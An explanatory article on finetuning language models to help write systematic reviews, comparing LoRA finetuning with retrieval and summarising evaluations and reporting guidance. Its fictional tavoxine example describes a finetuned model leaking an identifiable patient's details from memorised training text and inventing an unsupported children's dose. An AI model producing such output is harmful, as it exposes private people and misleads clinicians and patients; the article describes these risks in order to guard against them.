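# Bias, privacy and inappropriate output in language models finetuned to review research evidence

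## How a language model is adapted to review research

In a systematic review, researchers collect every study that bears on one question, following rules they set beforehand, and work out what the results show together. It is the main form of evidence synthesis, which combines the results of many studies by a stated method. Doctors and drug regulators rely on these reviews, which are slow to produce. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a standard handbook, report that a review often takes more than two years to finish after its plan is published. Some research teams try to shorten the work with a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. They train an existing model further on a field's papers, then use it to extract data, answer questions about the studies and draft the review.

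A language model finetuned to review research can reproduce bias from its training literature in the review. It can also reveal personal or confidential text, or produce inappropriate content, such as medical advice that no study supports. *PRISMA-DFLLM* (Susnjak, 2023) lists these harms together in a proposed reporting checklist. The example below follows one review from start to finish to show where each harm comes from. Both the review and its drug, a daily migraine-prevention tablet called tavoxine, are fictional.

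### The stages of a review

The team starts with a question. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain in *Starting a review*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, that questions about treatments usually have four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Cochrane is an international non-profit network that produces reviews of health research. Here the question is whether tavoxine, compared with a placebo, reduces the number of migraine days a month in adults with migraine.

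The reviewers then publish a protocol, a plan stating which studies they will include and how they will analyse them. They do this early because people who already know the findings may unintentionally choose rules that suit them. The tavoxine protocol is limited to randomised trials, which assign patients to drug or placebo by chance.

The team then searches journal databases and trial registers. Cochrane requires teams to plan a search without limits on language or publication status, since either limit can bias which studies are found. Suppose the search returns 1,900 records. In screening, reviewers read the titles and abstracts, then the full text of whatever still looks relevant. They discard studies that don't meet the protocol's rules, such as a study in rats or a case report (an article about a single patient), which leaves five trials.

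Data extraction means copying the facts of each trial into a common form: the number of participants, the dose, the results and the side effects. Lasserson and colleagues say at least two people should do this independently, as with the selection of studies, so that one person's mistakes can be caught before they enter the review. Cochrane will not publish a review by a single person.

Reviewers then judge each trial's risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct made its result wrong in one direction. The tool that Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe covers five sources of trouble:

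- the randomisation itself
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing outcome data
- the way researchers measured the outcome
- the choice of which result to report

Each of the five domains of bias gets a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, and the overall rating is at least as bad as the worst of the five. The overall rating applies to one result, so a single trial can have several. In tavoxine trial C, for example, a fifth of the patients on the drug stopped filling in their headache diaries. If these were the patients the drug did not help, the drug looks more effective than it is, and the result is rated high risk.

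The last step is synthesis. If the trials are similar enough, this can be a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of two or more studies. Most methods use a weighted average, which *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) gives as Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ, where Yᵢ is the effect in trial i and Wᵢ is that trial's weight. In the most common version, the weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, a measure of how far chance alone could have moved the result. Large trials have small standard errors, so they get more weight.

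| Trial | Age of patients | Change in migraine days a month, against placebo | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18–64 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 18–64 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 18–64 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| D | 65 and over | −0.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| E | 65 and over | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4 |

The effects multiplied by their weights add up to −17.3 and the weights add up to 17, so the weighted average is −1.02, or about one fewer migraine day a month. A careful team would also notice that the drug seems to do almost nothing for older patients, and would report the two age groups separately.

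### Training a model on the literature

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights (unrelated to the weights in a meta-analysis). Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. For example, if "days" follows "tavoxine reduced the number of migraine" in the training text, an adjustment might raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.32.

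For training on pairs of a prompt and a reply, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as making this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the reply, and y₍<t₎ is the sequence of tokens before it. The sum runs over every position in every reply. It doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so a claim from a fraudulent trial changes the parameters in the same way as a claim from a sound one.

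Developers first pretrain a model on a huge and varied body of text. A review team then turns it into a domain-specific model, one adapted to a single field, through continued pretraining, finetuning or both. In continued pretraining, the team trains the model to predict every next token in a large body of raw text from the field, such as whole neurology papers. Finetuning uses a smaller, chosen set of texts or examples, often questions with answers, and typically comes after continued pretraining.

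Full finetuning changes every parameter. With GPT-3, a general model from OpenAI with 175 billion of them, that means a new 350-gigabyte file for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method. The parameters sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + BA

Training changes only B and A. For example, a small W₀ with 100 rows and 100 columns holds 10,000 numbers. If B has 100 rows and 2 columns, and A has 2 rows and 100 columns, they hold only 200 numbers each. Their product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, so it can be added to W₀. The team therefore trains 400 parameters instead of 10,000.

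The shared dimension, here 2, is the rank. In general, the number of trained parameters is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, compared with inputs times outputs for the full matrix, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). For a more realistic matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 8, that is 65,536 trained parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. This saving limits which matrices BA can be. At rank 2, each column of BA has to be a mixture of the same two columns of B.

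B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the original before training begins. After training, the team can permanently add BA to W₀, which makes the model no slower, or keep B and A in a separate file. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced that file to 35 megabytes.

### From a paper to training pairs

*Automating Research Synthesis with Domain-Specific Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Susnjak, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to turn papers into the questions and answers needed to finetune a model for a specific review. The review covered 17 education papers on dashboards that show university students data about their own learning.

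The researchers' software first had GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI, summarise each paper. GPT-4 used the summaries to write a list of questions that could be answered from each of the 17 papers, and the researchers added more. GPT-4 then answered every question for each paper. The software also split the papers into sections, and again into pieces of about a paragraph, and GPT-4 wrote more question-and-answer pairs from each piece. A last batch, about 2% of the 1,503 pairs, drew on the answers from all the papers to cover questions about the literature as a whole.

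GPT-4 then wrote ten rewordings of each question and kept the answer the same, since users will ask for the same fact in different words. This brought the training set to 16,423 question-answer pairs. Each question names the dataset and the paper, and each answer ends with a source tag.

The question in a tavoxine pair in this format might be how many patients left the study, "according to the Tavoxine2026 dataset, in the okafor2021 paper". The answer would be that 14 of 212 patients on the drug left before week 12, followed by "Source: okafor2021". A reviewer can use the tag to check the answer against the paper, but the model predicts the tag just as it predicts the rest of the answer, so a correct-looking tag does not prove that the answer came from that paper. A model trained on such pairs learns from GPT-4's account of the papers, not from their original wording. If GPT-4 misread a table,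 the training data repeats the error in eleven phrasings.

### Retrieval

Facts can also be kept outside the model, either instead of finetuning or alongside it. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for the passages most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model's parameters do not change. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compares answering without documents to a closed-book exam and retrieval to an open-book one. In the paper's notation, an ordinary finetuned model goes from a question (Q) to an answer (A), while a model with retrieval goes from the question plus documents (Q + D) to the answer.

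If a reviewer asks for the number of withdrawals in trial B, a finetuned model without retrieval generates a number from its parameters. With retrieval, the paragraph on withdrawals is part of the input, and the reviewer can read it too. The answer then depends on whether the search found the right paragraph. Teams can also combine finetuning with retrieval, as Zhang and colleagues do by finetuning on questions that come with documents, some deliberately irrelevant, so that the training also covers imperfect searches.

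### What "bias" means

People who write reviews and people who study language models both use the word "bias" frequently, often to mean different things. Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* defines it as "systematic error or deviation from the truth". Unlike chance errors, which tend to cancel out as data accumulate, systematic errors remain.

A study's risk of bias is the judgement made in the stages above, such as the "high" rating for trial C, which had missing diaries. It is about one result and how researchers produced it.

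Publication bias concerns which results reach readers. Page, Sterne and colleagues note in *ROB-ME* that the size, direction or P value of a result (a measure of how surprising the result would be if the treatment did nothing) can influence whether anyone reports it. If tavoxine's maker had run a sixth trial, found no effect and not published it, the published trials would make the drug look better than it is, even if each was flawless.

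Corpus bias is a systematic difference between a model's training texts and all the relevant evidence. Publication bias contributes to it, because a team can't train on reports it can't find. But a corpus can be biased even when every trial has been published. Susnjak points to journals that are behind paywalls or whose terms forbid finetuning on their content.

A model shows social bias when its output treats or portrays people differently, without good reason, because of their sex, ethnicity, age or another such trait. A mild example would be a draft in which men "report" migraines and women "complain of" them.

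Biased trials, missing trials and condescending language about patients can each occur without the others. A trial at low risk of bias may be missing from the corpus, and a corpus that includes every trial may still contain a lot of condescending language about patients.

### Where the three harms enter the tavoxine review

Now suppose the team finetunes a model on the several thousand migraine papers it can lawfully use, then uses the model to extract the data and write the first draft.

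The first harm is bias, a systematic error in a review's data, conclusions or wording that the model carries over from its training texts. Trials D and E, which studied older patients, appeared in a journal whose publisher forbids training on its articles. When asked for the results of all tavoxine trials, the model returns only A, B and C. Their weighted average is −16.5 divided by 9, or −1.83 migraine days a month, nearly twice the benefit of −1.02 across all five trials. The 95% confidence interval, the usual range for uncertainty due to chance, runs from −2.49 to −1.18 and excludes the five-trial average. The interval does not reveal the error because it accounts only for chance, not for missing trials. The draft then recommends the drug for "adults", and an older patient has no way of knowing that the evidence covers only people up to 64. Social bias is also part of this harm when it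 comes from the training texts.

A privacy violation is output that reveals information about an identifiable person, or confidential text, to people with no right to it. The case report mentioned earlier described a 41-year-old church organist in a small town, with a rare inherited clotting disorder, whose liver failed after three weeks on tavoxine. It gave no name, but anybody from the town would know who it was. Screening excluded the report from the review, but it was still in the training set, which included the field's papers wholesale. When a reviewer asks about liver problems, the model outputs details of the organist, the town and the disorder, so a draft meant for summary figures now includes information that identifies a patient. This happens through memorisation, the ability to reproduce text or facts from particular training documents, which researchers can measure. Confidential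 documents can leak in the same way. Cumpston and colleagues mention drug companies' unpublished clinical study reports, which reviewers increasingly use.

Inappropriate output is content that should not appear in a review, such as unsafe advice, demeaning language or invented evidence. The discussion in the tavoxine draft includes the sentence "Children aged 6 to 11 should start at half the adult dose," but no tavoxine trial enrolled a child. Training rewards likely continuations, and this sentence is likely after a paragraph about doses because papers on other migraine drugs contain many like it. An ordinary extraction error, such as giving trial B's dose as 50 mg when it was 15 mg, needs correcting because the review needs that fact, whereas the sentence about children has to be removed because there is no right dose to replace it with.

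The categories overlap at the edges. A demeaning remark about women with migraine is social bias and inappropriate output at once.

### One model behind many reviews

All of this happens within one review, but finetuned models can also be shared. A LoRA file is small enough to send to a colleague, and Susnjak lists sharing models between teams and institutions as one benefit of the approach.

Suppose ten teams are reviewing migraine drugs, and each has a 5% chance of getting the dose in trial B wrong. If they work separately, the chance that all ten get it wrong is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten instead take the dose, unchecked, from one finetuned model that has the same 5% chance of error and gives everyone the same answer, the chance that all ten get it wrong is 5%. The expected number of reviews with the wrong dose is 0.5 in both cases, but with the shared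 model either all ten have it wrong or none do.

Errors shared between reviews matter because readers take agreement between reviews as confirmation. So do people who write overviews, which compile the evidence from several systematic reviews. They see ten reviews with the same error as ten separate findings. Within a single team, two people who each accept the model's figure have not extracted the data independently, even if the team reports in the methods section that they did.

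An error can also come from the original model. Every LoRA adaptation of that model keeps its weights, W₀, unchanged, so two teams that shared no files and trained on different papers can still produce models with the same mistake.

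## Should the model be trained on the evidence or given it to read?

Finetuning stores what a model learns from the tavoxine trials in its parameters, mixed with everything from pretraining, whereas retrieval keeps the trial reports in a separate collection. Researchers disagree about which suits a systematic review. The choice matters for all three harms because biased, private or wrong text is much harder to remove from a model's parameters than from that collection.

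### The case for training

Susnjak argued for finetuning in his 2023 proposal, PRISMA-DFLLM. PRISMA is a widely used set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews, and DFLLM stands for domain-specific finetuned large language models. His main complaint is that reviewers waste effort repeating work. Reviews go out of date, and few teams update them. When somebody starts a new review several years later, even the same team has to reread every study to answer a new research question.

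Under the proposal, a team searches for and screens papers as in any systematic review, so it selects the model's training material by a stated method. The team turns the chosen papers into training data and finetunes an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download. After testing the model, the team uses it to help with data extraction and synthesis, and reports the whole process against a checklist. When new trials appear, the team trains the model on those as well. That would make it cheaper to run a living systematic review, one that is updated as evidence arrives. Teams could also divide the work, with one group preparing data and another training the model, then share the finished model.

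Susnjak argued in 2023 that the best general models lacked specialised depth, and that outsiders couldn't finetune them because their owners kept the parameters secret. Open models and LoRA had recently made finetuning affordable. He also cited LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters that its developers had finetuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

LIMA provides weaker support for training the model on the evidence than it appears to. Its developers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that a few examples are enough to teach it how to respond. A review team needs finetuning to add facts, such as the number of withdrawals in a particular trial. Susnjak acknowledged this conclusion and argued that finetuning could still add knowledge, but the proposal included no experiment showing this.

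A year later, Susnjak and colleagues also argued that a systematic review should rest on the studies its authors selected. A general model's pretraining may include plenty of text about migraine, and if the model answers from that text, the review will contain evidence nobody screened. To address this, they used the tags described earlier, which are also supposed to steer the model towards what it learned from the selected papers. The idea is reasonable, but every finetuned model in their experiment had the tags, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

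### Models trained for one step of a review

Other teams have finetuned models for particular steps of a review. The largest effort is LEADS, described in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The team built it from Mistral-7B, an open general model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on 633,759 examples of searching, screening and data extraction. The examples came from 21,335 medical reviews and the publications and trial-register entries linked to them.

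The search examples show how a small model can outdo the larger one that helped to train it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, for a search query, the results typically included fewer than 10% of the studies in the published review. So they worked backwards from the included studies, using GPT-4o to pick out search terms from each one and software to join the terms into one long query. They discarded queries that found less than a fifth of the studies, and the remaining ones found 82% on average. They then trained LEADS to write such queries from the review question alone.

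The test was strict because it counted only as many results from each search as the review had studies. LEADS found 24.7% of the target publications, compared with 5.8% for GPT-4o given a plain request and about 21% for the best prompted alternative. Pooling the results of ten queries raised LEADS's figure above 70%.

The gains in extraction were smaller. Two people checked a sample of the extracted data by hand. For study characteristics, LEADS was right 66.2% of the time and GPT-4o 59.7%. For trial results, the numbers a meta-analysis needs, accuracy was 56.7% for LEADS, 55.7% for GPT-4o and 53.2% for Mistral-7B before finetuning. Finetuning on hundreds of thousands of examples had raised accuracy on trial results by only 3.5 percentage points, and more than four in ten of the extracted results were still wrong.

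Wang and colleagues also tested LEADS with 16 experts. Fourteen clinicians each chose ten studies from lists of 30 candidates. With LEADS they found 81% of the right studies in 449 seconds, compared with 77% in 580 seconds without it. Two researchers extracted data with 85% accuracy using LEADS and 80% without it, and LEADS again reduced the time by about a quarter. These gains are useful, but Wang and colleagues point out that a real review may have thousands of candidates instead of 30.

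Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, finetuned a much smaller model for a single review of generative AI in undergraduate computer science teaching. They started with an open model of 1.2 billion parameters and trained all of them on 315 titles and abstracts that people had marked for inclusion or exclusion. Training took about two minutes. They then ran the model on 8,277 other records from the same review.

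Human screeners had kept 34 of those records, and the finetuned model kept 31 of them. It also kept about 1,120 that people had rejected, so only 2.7% of its selections were right. Before finetuning, the model was useless as a screener because it kept nearly everything, including all 34 relevant records and some 7,700 irrelevant ones. The finetuned model would cut the reading by 86%, though it missed three relevant studies. Yamoah and colleagues suggest using it as a second screener alongside a person who reads every record and could catch such misses.

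The team deliberately included many relevant papers in the training set, 121 out of 315, although only about 2% of the records in this review were relevant. At that rate, people would first have to screen about 6,000 records to find 121 relevant papers, which is most of the work the model is supposed to save. The study leaves open how few relevant papers would be enough.

The newest of these models, TRoB-1, was published in November 2026 and judges risk of bias. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*. They finetuned Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, on 4,321 reviewers' judgements of 1,753 trials. TRoB-1 follows the original version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, which rates each domain as low, unclear or high risk. A reviewer selects a passage from the trial report, and the model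 returns a rating with a supporting quotation. If the quotation isn't in the passage, software makes the model try again.

Li and colleagues tested TRoB-1 on 161 judgements from 24 new trials. Two clinicians chose the passages separately, so each model has two scores. TRoB-1 matched the expert reference ratings 73.9% and 73.3% of the time, clearly better than Gemma 2 without finetuning, which matched them 60.2% and 52.2% of the time. However, 110 of the 161 reference ratings were "low risk", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 68%.

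Agreement rose substantially, to 82.0% and 84.5%, after the two clinicians corrected TRoB-1's ratings, and neither clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one. The largest gain was in the high-risk ratings, which should make a reader doubt a result. Of the 27 high-risk ratings, TRoB-1 alone identified 15 with one clinician's passages and 16 with the other's. After checking, the figures were 20 and 23.

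The whole process took about 20 minutes per trial. The two experts who set the reference ratings had needed 40 to 45 minutes without the model, though they could also consult protocols and registers. One clinician spent 330 of 455 minutes finding the right passages, which retrieval software could do.

LEADS, the screening model and TRoB-1 learned how to do a task from training, but they take the facts about a particular study from the text in their input. Their results are therefore decent evidence for training a model in the skills of reviewing, but almost no evidence for storing the studies in its parameters. The baselines were also fairly weak. The screening model and TRoB-1 were each compared only with the same small model before finetuning, and the strongest model compared with LEADS was GPT-4o, released in 2024.

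### Keeping documents in-house

Reviewers sometimes work with confidential documents, such as unpublished clinical study reports. A team that finetunes an open model can run it on its own computers, so nobody has to upload a report to an outside company. Li and colleagues criticise earlier risk-of-bias studies for relying on commercial models over the internet, which gives researchers less control over their data. They ran TRoB-1 through a locally hosted web page. The model can also run on a laptop, where it gave the same rating as on the server for 319 of 322 inputs.

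This is a good argument for a local model, but a local model doesn't have to be finetuned. A team can download an open model, leave its parameters unchanged and give it the documents to read on the same laptop. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) also recommends small local models for sensitive material, and its protocol adjusts only the models' instructions.

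Finetuning can send documents to a third party. In the 2024 experiment, the software sent all 17 papers over the internet to GPT-4, which wrote the training questions and answers. This did no harm because the papers were already published, but a team that used the same method on a drug company's confidential report would have disclosed it before training began. Susnjak and colleagues recommend that future teams use local models to write the questions and answers, mainly because of cost.

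### The case for giving the model the evidence

The main argument for retrieval is that people can check, correct or withdraw text stored outside the model. Suppose a journal retracts tavoxine trial B because the data were fabricated. A team using retrieval deletes the report and any notes made from it, and later searches won't return them. A team with a finetuned model can't look up which parameters hold trial B. It has to delete every question and answer about the trial from the training data, in all eleven phrasings, rewrite the answers that summarise the trials as a group, and train again from the original model. Training took about 70 hours on one graphics processor in the 2024 experiment.

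Seventy hours is tolerable. The copies are a bigger problem, because the teams that received the old model still have versions trained on trial B. A living review has to both add and withdraw evidence. PRISMA-DFLLM makes adding evidence to a model easier, but withdrawing it is much harder.

Several tools already work by retrieval. *ROBoto2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) presents a free web platform for judging risk of bias. The platform converts a trial's PDF into text and finds the passages relevant to each question, then a general model proposes an answer and a person reviews it. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) lists Deep Research, Elicit and Open Evidence among the tools already in use. Deep Research is an agent, a model that plans and runs its own searches over many steps. Polzak and colleagues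 argue that a model for medical evidence has to take in the latest findings, because new trials keep changing what doctors know, and they give retrieval as one way to do this.

Prompting can also do some of what finetuning does. In Susnjak's 2026 protocol, the team first fixes the rules of the task, such as the criteria for including a study. A small model applies them to examples that people have already labelled. A larger model then reviews the small model's mistakes and proposes better instructions, and software scores the new version on other labelled examples. The result is a page of instructions that anyone can read, dispute and edit, unlike a file of parameters. The method needs tasks with agreed right answers, so it suits screening better than open-ended synthesis.

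Prompted general models have a mixed record at assessing risk of bias. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from spring 2025, including ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek V3, on the full text of 200 trials. It measured their agreement with published human ratings by κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the original Cochrane tool, κ was 0.27 to 0.39. With the current five-domain tool it was only 0.06 to 0.13, though trained people reach just 0.15 to 0.20 with each other. The models tended to raise concerns where people had none.

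*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) is more positive about the current tool and reports commendable accuracy with structured prompts. Nyrhi and colleagues conclude that people must supervise such models, and they call for task-specific tuning, which Li and colleagues later did. TRoB-1's κ before human checking was 0.46 on the original tool. The trials were different and a person had picked out the passages, so the two studies can't be compared directly.

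### A direct comparison on 17 papers

The 2024 experiment by Susnjak and colleagues is valuable because it compared finetuning with retrieval on the same review, the one on student dashboards. They finetuned Mistral-7B on the 16,423 question-answer pairs twice, once with ordinary LoRA and once with NEFTune. During training, NEFTune adds random noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The noise is meant to stop the model from depending on the exact wording of a question.

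The researchers tested two versions of retrieval. One searched the original articles, and the other searched the prepared questions and answers that the finetuned models had trained on. The researchers also combined NEFTune with retrieval over the prepared data. As a baseline, they tested an unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version of the model already trained to follow instructions.

GPT-4 wrote three further rewordings of each question for the test and kept the reference answers the same, which gave 4,962 test items. For example, the training set contained eleven wordings of a question about how one paper's findings inform future research, and the test contained three more. GPT-4 also marked the answers by comparing each one with its reference and labelling it as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the reference.

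| Method | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEFTune | 89.2% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| LoRA | 87.7% | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Retrieval over the prepared data | 84.7% | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| NEFTune plus retrieval over the prepared data | 63.2% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Retrieval over the original articles | 18.3% | 29.7% | 52.0% |
| Unmodified model | 14.5% | 25.8% | 59.7% |

Finetuning raised the share of supported answers from 14.5% to almost 90%, so a small model can learn the contents of 17 papers. This result settles the doubt from 2023 about whether finetuning can add facts. The 1.5-point gap between NEFTune and LoRA is too small to matter much.

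A high score on this test partly means that the model has memorised the papers, or at least GPT-4's account of them. The reference answers were in the training set, each with eleven phrasings of its question, and training went through the set 150 times, so the model saw each answer about 1,650 times. Memorisation is a legitimate aim for a system meant to recall facts from 17 papers, but the test does not show how the model would handle a question whose answer was not in the training data. As the authors put it, "The LLM model can only know what it has been taught." Success at this task and the risk of leaking private text both come from memorisation.

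Retrieval over the prepared data had a similar advantage, because its database also contained the answers. The poor result for the original articles is harder to interpret. An accurate answer drawn from an article could still differ from the summary GPT-4 had written, and on a finer five-point scale GPT-4 rated 52% of these answers as partly consistent with the reference and 6% as fully consistent. The search method was simple, and a replacement was planned. Retrieval answers were also limited to three sentences. The paper is inconsistent about which model wrote them, naming Mistral-7B-Instruct in one place and GPT-3.5 Turbo in another. The 18.3% is therefore a result for one basic system from 2024 and doesn't show how well retrieval works in general.

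Retrieval over the prepared data made fewer errors than NEFTune, with 4.6% of its answers contradicting the reference (roughly 230) against 6.9% (roughly 340). That is 2.3 points lower, but its share of unsettled answers, which the reference could neither confirm nor refute, was 6.8 points higher. A team should therefore prefer retrieval if a contradicted answer does at least three times as much harm as an unsettled one. That seems likely for a dose or a death count, since a wrong number can go straight into a meta-analysis.

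The weakest results were on questions about the literature as a whole, which are the questions a review is meant to answer. The reference supported NEFTune's answers to 95.5% of the questions drawn from paper summaries, but only 56% of the review-level questions, and it contradicted the answers to another 43% of the review-level questions. The test included only 75 review-level questions, and such questions made up only 2% of the training data, so more examples might help. The paper also suggests building review-level conclusions from the more reliable answers about single papers.

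An author with expertise in the topic then checked NEFTune's answers on 11 main findings of the published review. Eight answers reproduced the finding, and two more did so only for a reader who knew the field's technical terms. The last gave the wrong total number of participants across the 17 papers, and a meta-analysis depends on totals like this.

Answers about one study of student dashboards show what a refuted answer can look like. The study found that students with a dashboard became more motivated by outside rewards such as grades, and that intrinsic motivation, the wish to learn for its own sake, fell in students with and without the dashboard. The LoRA and NEFTune models produced identical answers that omitted this fall. The answer produced with retrieval also omitted it and added a claim about higher final grades that was not in the reference. Any of these answers would give a reader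 a better opinion of dashboards than the study justified.

The source tags did not help with errors like this. When the researchers asked how a dashboard advances online teaching, LoRA answered with feedback and motivation, but the reference answer was about scheduling lab sessions and avoiding limits on a shared computing account. LoRA's answer still ended with the correct tag, which was easy because the question had already named the paper. Testing whether a tag identifies a source would have required leaving the paper's name out of the question.

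Combining the methods lowered the score to 63.2%. The authors suspect that the retrieved text confused the finetuned model, which had learned to answer without documents. Zhang and colleagues' RAFT method, described earlier, addresses this by including documents in the training examples. A team that wants both finetuning and retrieval should probably train the model for both from the start.

### When the model has the right studies

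Retrieval can fail because the search misses a passage. Polzak and colleagues removed that possibility by giving models the studies that Cochrane reviewers had used. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. The model receives the full text of each study where it is free to use, and otherwise the abstract. It can answer that an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another, that the effect is uncertain, or that there is not enough data.

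Of the 24 general and medical models tested, the best was DeepSeek V3, a general model, which matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study by itself pointed to the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did.

Those questions most need a reviewer's judgment. If three small tavoxine trials each reported a benefit but had all lost a third of their patients, a careful reviewer might call the effect uncertain. The models tended to repeat what the studies reported, and "uncertain effect" was the answer they most often missed. Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence, but the problem remained. Biased trial results could therefore reach a review's conclusions uncorrected even if retrieval worked perfectly.

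Medical finetuning did not help either. Polzak and colleagues found that none of the medically finetuned models they tested did better than the general models they came from, and most did worse. Wang and colleagues also found that medical models did worse than general ones at data extraction, and they suspect the cause was finetuning on question-and-answer data.

This counts against the idea that general medical training makes a model a better reviewer. It doesn't refute PRISMA-DFLLM, which would train a model on the papers of one review. But the 2024 version of this approach also used question-and-answer data, so the resulting model may have become worse at weighing evidence while learning facts. The 2024 test could not have detected this because it measured only recall.

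The 62.4% score in MedEvidence comes from a test of models from May 2025 or earlier, and general models have become much stronger since then. Progress has already weakened one argument from 2023, that general models know too little about specialised fields, and has made it easier to do without a search. The longer inputs in the LEADS tests averaged about 10,000 tokens, so 17 papers of that length would total about 170,000, which GPT-4.1 could already accept at once. A team with a small review can now give a model every included paper in full, although accuracy in MedEvidence fell as the input grew longer.

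Stronger general models also make finetuning harder to justify. A specialised model with 9 billion parameters now has to perform better than the best general model a team can get, given the same passage and good instructions. If documents can't be sent outside the organisation, the comparison is with the best open model that runs on the team's own machines. Neither the screening model nor TRoB-1 has been tested this way.

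### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept finetuning a model for a skill such as screening, with the paper included in the input. They disagree about whether to store the studies' findings in the model's parameters. Susnjak sees this as the purpose of finetuning, because it produces something that a field can keep, extend and pass on. Someone who favours retrieval would pass on the collection of documents instead, and improve the model separately.

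Copyright makes it difficult to share the evidence. Susnjak and colleagues could not publish even their summaries of the 17 papers, because of publishers' restrictions. It is unclear whether the law allows people to share a finetuned model instead, which carries the content without the files, and Susnjak's proposal lists this among the questions that still need research. Mistakes are also harder to correct in a shared model, because its owner doesn't control the copies, whereas the owner of a document collection can correct it for everyone who uses it.

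The two sides also differ on how to keep outside knowledge out of a review. Finetuning with source tags relies on the model to draw on the selected papers, but the model still has what it learned in pretraining. Retrieval has the same weakness, because a model can answer from its parameters instead of the passage it receives. Retrieval is easier to check, though, because the reviewer can read the retrieved paragraph directly, while a source tag only names the paper to open.

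## The case for validation, reporting and human responsibility

The main organisations that publish systematic reviews apply the same rules to finetuned models, retrieval tools and any other kind of AI. Reviewers may use a tool if they can show that it is fit for the task, keep it under human oversight and report how they used it. Under these rules, a team that finetunes a model has to show that the model is good enough for its own review, but doesn't have to prove that finetuning beats retrieval.

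### The joint statement of November 2025

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes reviewers responsible for demonstrating that a tool won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (an Australian organisation for evidence-based health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence set out this position together. If a finetuned model gets the dose in tavoxine trial B wrong, the review's authors are accountable, even if someone else built the model.

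Authors should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, for example about which studies to include, their risk of bias or the strength of the evidence. Help with spelling and grammar generally doesn't count. For each tool, they should report:

- its name and version, and when they used it
- which parts of the review it affected
- the evidence that it works, both in general and for this review
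- any interest they have in it, financial or otherwise
- its limitations, including potential biases, and how these might affect the review

They should also publish the prompts, outputs, datasets and code where practical. They remain responsible for obeying the law on copyright, confidentiality and data protection.

Flemyng and colleagues treat the use of AI as a trade-off in planning a review, and the right choice depends on who will use the results and how much error they can tolerate. In rapid reviews, for instance, one person often screens abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Using AI as a second screener could reduce that risk.

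The statement also calls on developers to publish how their tools work, how they tested them and what data they used. It gives two examples of possible bias, training or testing only on papers in English or only on open-access papers, which it says may or may not matter for a particular review. In the tavoxine review the gap matters a great deal, because the two trials the team couldn't train on are the only ones in older patients. Readers would not learn this from a report that said only that "some papers were unavailable".

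### What RAISE adds

The joint statement builds on longer guidance called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). In *Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE)*, Thomas (2025) explains that people kept asking him and his colleagues which tools to use, but there was too little evidence to answer. Thomas leads the development of EPPI-Reviewer, software for systematic reviews, and declares this as an interest.

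The first of the three RAISE documents assigns responsibilities to each group involved in producing reviews, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. Thomas and Hair presented the updated guidance to a US National Academies committee in April 2026 in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*.

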